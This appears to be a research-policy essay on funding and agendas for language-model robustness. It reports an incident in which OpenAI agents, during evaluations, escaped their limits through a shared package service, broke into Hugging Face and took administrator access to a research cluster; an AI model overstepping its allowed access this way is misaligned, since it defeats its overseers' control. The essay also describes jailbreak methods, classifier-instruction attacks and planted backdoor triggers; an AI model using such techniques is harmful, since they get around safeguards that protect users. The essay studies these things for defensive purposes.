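| Anthropic, bounty for its early classifiers | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | Testing one defence | All |

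Two grants in the table are mainly for research on attacks and have a published amount, and together they total about $1.55 million. The true total must be far higher, because FAR.AI alone raised twenty times as much and spends a good part of its effort on attacks. But most funders do not publish how much of their money goes to research on attacks, so nobody can show from public figures that it is underfunded. Supporters of more funding should admit this, and funders could easily provide the missing figures by labelling their grants.

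Numbers of applicants aren't enough to establish a severe shortage of funding either. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60 of those. Some of the other 700 applications were probably good, but many may have been weak or off topic.

### A decade of slow progress

Researchers have worked on adversarial images since 2013, with money from companies and governments, but Rando and colleagues still describe even a simplified version of the problem as largely unsolved. The problem looks harder for language models, so a sceptical funder could fairly ask what another decade of funding would achieve.

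The earlier work produced knowledge even where it failed to produce robust networks. Researchers working on image models learned to test a defence with attacks designed to beat it, and the same method later exposed weaknesses in twelve published defences for language models. A company relying on one of those defences would have been worse off without that finding. Repeated failure to make models robust also gives designers a good reason to build systems like CaMeL, which limit the damage after an attack on the model succeeds.

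However, language-model researchers kept testing defences against old attacks for years after image researchers had explained the mistake, so they ignored knowledge that was already available. The most visible recent gains, in the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, also came more from companies' engineering than from theory. This record is a good reason not to fund another defence of the same type, but it has less bearing on questions that few people have tried to answer.

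A more awkward problem is that fundamental research may take too long to help. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call that such research in a young field often takes many years or even decades to yield anything useful, but judged that there might still be enough time. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and has a team that plans for that case.

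Suppose a project has a 20% chance of producing a useful method, but only after ten years. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the method will come too late, the project's chance of being useful in time falls to 10%, and it may still be worth funding. If the funder thinks there is a 90% chance that it will come too late, the project's chance falls to 2%, and quicker work will usually look better. People who agree about the science can therefore disagree about the grant because they disagree about how soon the method will be needed.

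### Companies have the money, the models and the motive

FAR.AI's results show that money and motive are not enough to make a model resist attacks. Google has plenty of both, and its model still did badly. It could presumably close much of the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI by copying what they do. Public tests or regulation might push Google to do that, but a research grant to a university would not.

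The case for outside funding is better judged by whether outside researchers have contributed anything that companies needed. They have contributed a lot to the understanding of attacks. Wei and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, explained jailbreaks as a conflict between training aims. Zou and colleagues' automated search for attacks came largely from Carnegie Mellon University, and a group based partly at Saarland University introduced indirect prompt injection.

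Their record on defences is more mixed. Researchers at Berkeley developed StruQ and SecAlign. Meta then took up SecAlign and worked with some of them to adapt it for agents, but adaptive attacks later beat the result. A team from Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL on an idea from Willison, an independent developer. But Anthropic built its classifiers and OpenAI its instruction hierarchy in-house, and Google researchers helped discover adversarial images.

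Even the clearest case of a finding that changed products, the theft of a model's layer by Carlini and colleagues, is hard to credit to outside or company research alone. The team included researchers from universities, OpenAI and Google, and both companies changed their interfaces in response. These examples suggest that outside research is useful and often works best in partnership with a company, which is also Bagchi's view.

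### Research without the best models

Bagchi accepts that universities can rarely train a large model from scratch. He argues that they seldom need to, because companies have released capable open-weight models, and adapting one takes a small fraction of the money and data. Universities also have a steady supply of able students who will work for less than industry pays, though he admits this is true only early in their careers.

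For many questions he is right. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in open-weight models, and nobody could have found it through a chat window. Attacks developed on small open models sometimes work on commercial ones, but not reliably. Open-weight models are even less useful for studying a whole product. An outsider cannot learn from them how well a company's monitors work together, how quickly it bans attackers, or whether all its safeguards fail on the same attack. OpenAI concedes that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

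Funding can remove part of this obstacle by paying for queries and computing time. The Alignment Project, for example, offers computing resources as well as grants of up to £1 million. But researchers cannot see a commercial model's activations or a company's records of caught attackers unless the company agrees. The AI Security Institute has some of this access because it tests leading systems before their release, and companies have reasons to cooperate with a government. A grant would not get a professor the same access.

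### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

Publishing attacks can help criminals. FAR.AI assembled its search from parts of published jailbreaks, and a criminal could do the same. People who plant prompt injections on websites already seem to share templates.

Secrecy also has value, but it was small in the one case where researchers measured it. Most attacks on the defence MELON worked without using the paper that described it. Defenders also suffer when researchers stay silent. OpenAI and Google could limit what their interfaces revealed only because someone had told them about the stolen layer, and other companies could learn from the paper about it.

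Security researchers usually handle this conflict by telling the manufacturer first, waiting for a fix, and then publishing. That works well for ordinary software flaws, but less well when nobody knows how to fix the weakness, since a fix might never come. Choi and colleagues, for example, published their forged-data attacks without having heard of any fix. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

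Researchers can also explain the principle behind an attack and report its success rate without publishing working prompts or the software that finds them. A funder can make such limits a condition of the grant, and can ask applicants to say who will benefit from the work if no fix exists. The risk of helping attackers justifies setting terms and occasionally refusing a project, but it is a poor reason to stop funding research on why attacks work, most of which gives criminals nothing to use.

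### One-off jailbreaks

Much of the literature on attacks adds little. One search method appears under 29 different names, and training agents on a larger collection of similar attacks showed no clear benefit in a study by He and colleagues. A student can produce a new jailbreak in a few weeks and publish it, whereas the search for one explanation that covers a hundred old jailbreaks may take years and fail.

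Outside money could make this worse. Funders who count papers or pay for each successful attack will get more jailbreaks. Bounties are useful for testing a particular product, but they pay for a successful attack and nothing extra for explaining why it worked. Grants can avoid this problem. The Oxford project starts from a known weakness in a family of defences and tests a general remedy, so it should teach other researchers something even if the remedy fails. The objection is sound against careless funding, but expert reviewers can usually distinguish proposals that seek explanations from those that would only produce more jailbreaks.

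### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Money spent on research into attacks can't be spent on other safety work, such as detecting models that deceive their developers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris ranked work on the misuse of hosted models below work on AI takeover, and even O'Gara would have given robustness no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' time. The same shares of Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 would be about $18 million to $35 million. This is only a rough guide because O'Gara was discussing time, not money, but even a modest share of the largest funder's budget would now be a lot of money for one subject.

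Money may also no longer be the field's main constraint. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. If so, the main drawback of a new grant for research on attacks is that it draws researchers away from other safety problems. It draws away fewer of them when it brings in people from outside the field, such as cryptographers or computer security experts, who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

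Funders also don't have to choose entirely between the two purposes, because research on backdoors and reward models serves both. A funder who cares mainly about misaligned AI has good reason to pay for that research but little reason to pay for a better filter against rude replies.

### More money, different money or better access?

The case for increasing total funding is the weakest of the three. Companies would spend too little on this research because it is a public good, but foundation funding has grown sixfold in two years, and nobody knows what share already goes to attacks. A funder should at least find out that share before raising the total. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not happen without the money. This is the right test, although applicants have an incentive to claim they pass it.

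There is a better case for changing the terms of the grants. If outside money is meant to support questions that outlast products, grants should last longer than products do. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered $50,000 to $5 million but expected a typical single project to take six months to two years. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, the latest call from Schmidt Sciences, offers funding for one to three years. The Challenge Fund gives at most £200,000 per project and pays monthly in arrears against milestones, which suits a planned experiment better than a search for a theory. Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for new university laboratories and research institutes, which is closer to what fundamental work needs.

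Another difficulty for universities is that Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs. On a project with $500,000 in direct costs, a university that normally adds 50% would receive $50,000 for indirect costs instead of $250,000. The funder was willing to treat some grants as gifts, on which certain universities waive the charge, but others may decline. The cap leaves more of each grant for the research itself, but it favours small nonprofits over the universities that Bagchi thinks are best placed to do the work.

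The field also depends heavily on one funder. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders put into AI safety in 2025. The figures are often best guesses and may count some money twice, but corrections are unlikely to change the overall pattern. If one funder's staff misjudge which questions matter, the mistake will affect most of the field. A second large funder with different advisers could therefore do more good than adding the same sum to the first one's budget. With the $250 million in giving forecast in the bulletin for 2026, the OpenAI Foundation will be large enough, and its *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of four areas. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to sponsor research that might embarrass the company.

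Access may matter most for questions about whole products, and it costs a funder little. Companies could let vetted researchers test frozen copies of their systems, with the filters, monitors and bans in place, and agree in advance that the researchers may publish. Governments could ask for this when they negotiate pre-release tests, and foundations could pay for the people and computing time once a company has agreed. Without such agreements, extra money will mostly buy more research on open-weight models, which outsiders can already study.

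## What a fundamental research agenda would cover

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) poses more than 200 research questions under 18 headings, which range from the scientific understanding of models to their place in society. A list that long can help a researcher find a neglected topic, but a funder with a limited budget has to choose among the questions and needs to know which matter most.

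Shorter agendas disagree about whether to secure the model itself or the system around it. In the part of its 2025 guide on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy accepted only methods that improve the worst behaviour of a single model, without filters or monitors around it. It wanted models that never try to break the rules, and especially wanted to rule out "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, takes nearly the opposite position. It treats the model as untrusted and relies on the software around it for security, much as an operating system protects itself from the programs it runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise studies whole systems instead of isolated models.

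Researchers also disagree about how realistic research problems should be. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, urges academics to give up some realism for problems they can measure and repeat. A working group on benchmarks at a November 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany wanted realistic tests whose content keeps changing, as Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues report in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*.

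Researchers agree more about how to test a defence. Schwinn and colleagues, the Dagstuhl group and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) all call for testing with attackers who adapt to the defence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names lowering attack success rates as the main challenge, but also warns that the people who test models by attacking them vary in skill and often lack rigour.

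### A model that never helps with one harm

Researchers can learn about a hard problem by trying an easier version of it. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb while leaving its other abilities intact. Companies forbid many things, and people disagree about many of them. By focusing on a single harm, researchers can write detailed marking rules and put all their effort into one defence.

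Let M be the original model and M′ the defended one. The defence succeeds if, for every attack algorithm A within the budget and every input x that A produces,

M′(x) adds no serious bomb-making information to what A and x already contain

and if M′ does everything else at least as well as M. The comparison with A and x excludes answers that only repeat a pasted passage, and the requirement about other abilities excludes a model that refuses everything.

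Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of $2,000 for queries. The attacker could see the instructions given to the model and its classifiers, and the probabilities of likely tokens, but not the weights. An answer counted as harmful only if it was accurate, went well beyond an encyclopedia's basic description and was complete enough for a schoolchild to build a lethal device. People marked the answers instead of an automated judge, so that no defence could use the judge as its own filter.

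They tested 16 defended systems: seven commercial models with ordinary safety training, three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained further to refuse known attacks, five existing classifiers, and a classifier of their own. Their own classifier reads both the request and the answer and works through a checklist. It blocks the exchange if its output isn't in the expected format, because that may mean someone has manipulated the classifier.

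| Defence | What it withstood | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training (seven models) | 321 known jailbreaks, on five of the seven | A hand-written question that approached the subject indirectly, in 20% to 100% of answers |
| Further training on 3,725 attacks (three copies) | The known jailbreaks and an automated search by another model | The indirect question, in 10% to 60% of answers |
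| An existing classifier running on GPT-4o | The known jailbreaks, the automated search and the indirect question | Text that gave instructions to the classifier |
| Wang and colleagues' own classifier | The automated search, the indirect question, instructions to the classifier and a random search for attack text | One of the 321 known jailbreaks |

All 16 systems failed against at least one kind of attack. Training on known attacks stopped similar ones, but the indirect question was different enough to get through. The classifier running on GPT-4o was capable enough to recognise the indirect question, but also to follow an attacker's instructions.

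Wang and colleagues improved their classifier through a public challenge, in which participants made over 3,000 attempts and found six attacks that worked. An old jailbreak then defeated it consistently. The scoring method lowers a classifier's threshold until it blocks every successful attack, and the score is the share of ordinary requests it then refuses. This classifier has no threshold, so missing that one jailbreak gave it the worst possible score, 100%. The score exaggerates the failure, although an attacker needs only one working jailbreak.

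Narrowing the harm makes answers easier to grade, but the attacker can still write anything in any language, which is probably the main reason the task stayed hard. Later classifiers would probably do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier. But even a defence that stopped every attack anyone tried might not meet the definition, which covers every attack within the budget.

The definition also relies on judges who can understand the answer. A model might someday give instructions in a code and label them gibberish. Wang and colleagues couldn't produce such a case, but they consider this possibility a flaw in their definition that could matter with more powerful models.

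Open Philanthropy suggested this task as an example project, but in the part of its guide that excludes filters, so Wang and colleagues' classifier would not have qualified.

### Definitions and worst cases

Unlike many studies of attacks, the one by Wang and colleagues specified a harm, a budget, a level of access and a marking rule. Open Philanthropy's guide is similarly clear about unlearning, which succeeds only if an attacker who has the weights, but not the removed information, cannot recover it. According to the guide, existing methods fail completely. Privacy researchers have not yet settled what they are protecting. As another Dagstuhl working group pointed out, it could be a single document, everything about one person, or a secret that several people share.

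Prompt injection also lacks an agreed definition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents sometimes need to follow instructions in text they fetch. A definition would therefore have to specify which of these instructions they may follow.

Schwinn and colleagues state the general problem mathematically. Let C(x) be the set of inputs an attacker may substitute for x, and let d measure how far the output of a model f moves from what it should be. The worst case is

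δ*(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x)

Researchers can rarely calculate δ* exactly, but an attack gives a lower limit and a proof gives an upper one:

damage from the best attack found ≤ δ*(x) ≤ damage the proof allows

Successful attacks put an upper limit on a model's robustness, and proofs put a lower limit on it. If these limits are far apart, nobody knows how robust the model is. The gap is usually wide for language models because automated attacks are weak and proofs cover little. Researchers can therefore learn as much from a stronger attack as from a stronger proof.

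When an automated attack fails, researchers need to know whether the model is robust or the search is poor. With image models, they could check by letting the attacker replace the whole picture. That attack should always succeed, so a failure meant that something was wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits on what the attacker can change, so the same check doesn't work there.

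Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing attack methods on a model trained to hide a key and reveal it only when the input contains a secret trigger. A successful input is then certain to exist, so a search that misses it has failed. But a random trigger gives a search few clues, so a method could fail this test and still be good at finding ordinary jailbreaks. Designers would have to choose triggers that are about as hard to find as real weaknesses.

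### Causes and guarantees

Open Philanthropy expected that a thorough search for harmful inputs might eventually become infeasible, and so preferred methods that don't need one. Latent adversarial training, for example, normally disturbs a model's activations by up to the same limit, ε, in every direction. The guide suggests fitting the limit to the activations that real text produces. For a disturbance δ, one version would be

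δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ ε²

where Σ records how activations vary together across a sample of text. This permits large disturbances in directions where activations vary a lot and only small ones elsewhere, so training should waste less effort on states that no input could cause. It could still miss the most important cases, because inputs that cause rare and serious failures may produce activations unlike any in the sample.

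Planted backdoors help researchers check their explanations of a model's behaviour, because the researchers already know the cause. Open Philanthropy wanted one team to plant backdoors with full control of the weights and another to detect the trigger while the model runs. It preferred triggers that are a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase. Backdoors with such triggers are presumably more like misbehaviour that nobody planted.

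Guarantees about the model itself are further off. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences come without guarantees, and that software for proving properties of networks works only on small ones. It predicts that some of these tools will eventually work on models with billions of parameters, at least for individual properties, but nobody has shown this yet. Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research is less hopeful. In his Dagstuhl abstract, printed by Günnemann and colleagues, he argues that security research on older kinds of machine learning could draw on a deep theory, but that a comparable understanding of language models seems out of reach for the foreseeable future.

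### Secure systems

Developers can get guarantees about an agent by limiting its actions, but someone has to write the limits. An Android developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, whereas an agent's job changes with every request. Suppose the user of the email assistant asks it to send Priya a summary that contains nothing sensitive. Software would have to translate this request into a formal policy that allows exactly the actions the request allows. Since "sensitive" has no fixed meaning, any check of whether the two match will sometimes be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore looks for a bound on how far the policy can depart from the request.

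Another difficulty concerns the tags that systems like CaMeL attach to data to record its source. When a model summarises 20 messages, the software has to assume that the summary depends on all of them, so it carries 20 tags. After a few more steps everything carries every tag, and the policy must either block almost everything or ignore the tags. One possible remedy is to leave each message out in turn:

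influence of message i = distance between P(action | all messages) and P(action | all messages except i)

If removing the newsletter hardly changes what the agent does, the software could drop the newsletter's tag. An attacker might defeat this simple version by putting the same instruction in two messages, because removing either one would leave the other in effect.

Designers also have to decide which weaknesses to repair first. A Dagstuhl working group proposed starting from the harm to a business and working back to the flaws that could cause it. The group distinguished an attacker's easiest route from the total exposure across all routes. If a system has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Closing one route lowers that chance to 34%, but a team that tracked only the easiest route would see no improvement.

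### Measurement and access

The Dagstuhl group on benchmarks described a cycle in which researchers publish a test, attack the systems in it, defend them and attack them again. The attacks and defences become specialised to that test, and companies have an incentive to train on it. The group wanted a standard framework to which anyone could add an attack or a defence, with test content that changes often. In an informal check, it also found that many items in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, so a small, well-chosen set could replace most of them, freeing resources for adaptive attacks.

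A different working group proposed a certificate for AI systems. An assessor would define a system's tasks and possible harms, measure how likely the harms are, and repeat the assessment as conditions change. Users would see the result as a badge. But the likelihood of harm depends on who attacks and what they have learned since the test, so a badge could mislead. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would show that a test predicts behaviour in real use, a question that should be answered before any badge is issued. It also seeks estimates for serious failures too rare to appear in a test.

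Schwinn and colleagues propose research interfaces that keep a fixed version of a commercial model available for a guaranteed period, so that outsiders can repeat experiments on it. They also suggest that companies supply test models with hidden keys, since outsiders know too little about commercial safeguards to imitate them.

Each line of research needs a standard for failure as well as success, because otherwise any result can pass for progress.

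| Component | Question | Progress | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definitions | Which outcomes count as a breach, and against which attackers? | Independent markers agree on nearly every case | Systems meet the definition and still do the harm it was meant to exclude |
| Automated search | Can software find weaknesses as reliably as skilled people? | One method finds most planted weaknesses and matches human testers on new defences | The method finds only the kinds of weakness its designers already knew |
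| Causes inside the model | What changes inside a model when an attack succeeds? | An internal measurement predicts which new attacks will work, and changing the cause stops them | The explanation fits old attacks only |
| Defences with guarantees | Which attacks can a developer rule out, and at what cost? | A proof covers realistic attacks on a full-sized model that remains useful | Attackers can easily avoid the set of attacks that the proof covers |
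| Secure system design | Can an agent stay within its user's wishes if an attacker controls the model? | The limits hold under attack and the agent completes nearly as many tasks | Users approve everything or switch the limits off |
| Measurement | Do test results predict what happens in use? | Systems that score better suffer fewer breaches later | Scores rise and breaches do not fall |
| Research access | Can outsiders study the systems that people use? | Another group repeats a result on the same version a year later | The company has withdrawn or changed the version |

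### One robust model or a secure system

Defenses against jailbreaks have to rely mostly on the model and its classifiers. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, limits outside the model give firmer protection. They are also easier to improve safely. When a developer removes actions from the permitted set, every action that was already blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model to resist one attack does not guarantee that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before.

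However, agents can break out of badly built limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outsider directing them. This happened during internal evaluations in which OpenAI had disabled some of the model's safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents used a shared software package service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

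The paper attributes the failure to limits that did not cover indirect routes, and does not treat it as proof that containment is hopeless. That is a fair reading, but it means engineers must find every indirect route before a capable agent does. Their job would be easier if the model were less inclined to look for one, which is a good reason to fund research on both containment and models' inclinations.

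### Simple problems or realistic ones

Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because software can detect slurs much more reliably than it can judge harm in general. They acknowledge that simplified problems can mislead. Image classifiers that withstood small changes to pixels sometimes failed when the colours changed. People also discovered that a simple rewording of requests could jailbreak most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Models may also improve so quickly that the simplified problem becomes irrelevant.

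Simple problems are still better for comparing search methods, since everyone can agree on the score, but they are a poor test of whether a product is safe. Researchers could check how useful a simple problem is by testing whether the methods that do best on it also do best on a realistic one. Wang and colleagues' task falls between simple and realistic, because it covers a narrow harm but doesn't restrict the attacker. However, it is expensive to repeat because it needs human judges.

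### Attacks or defences first

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025. More research on attacks is still needed, because developers need a search method that works on unfamiliar defences, for both training and testing, and a large supply of jailbreaks doesn't give them one. Work on limiting agents' actions can proceed without such a method, because those guarantees don't depend on which attacks exist.

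Developers will usually combine several defences, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* calls for research on which defences reinforce each other and which are redundant when combined. A second filter adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first, and researchers have to attack the two together to find out whether it does.
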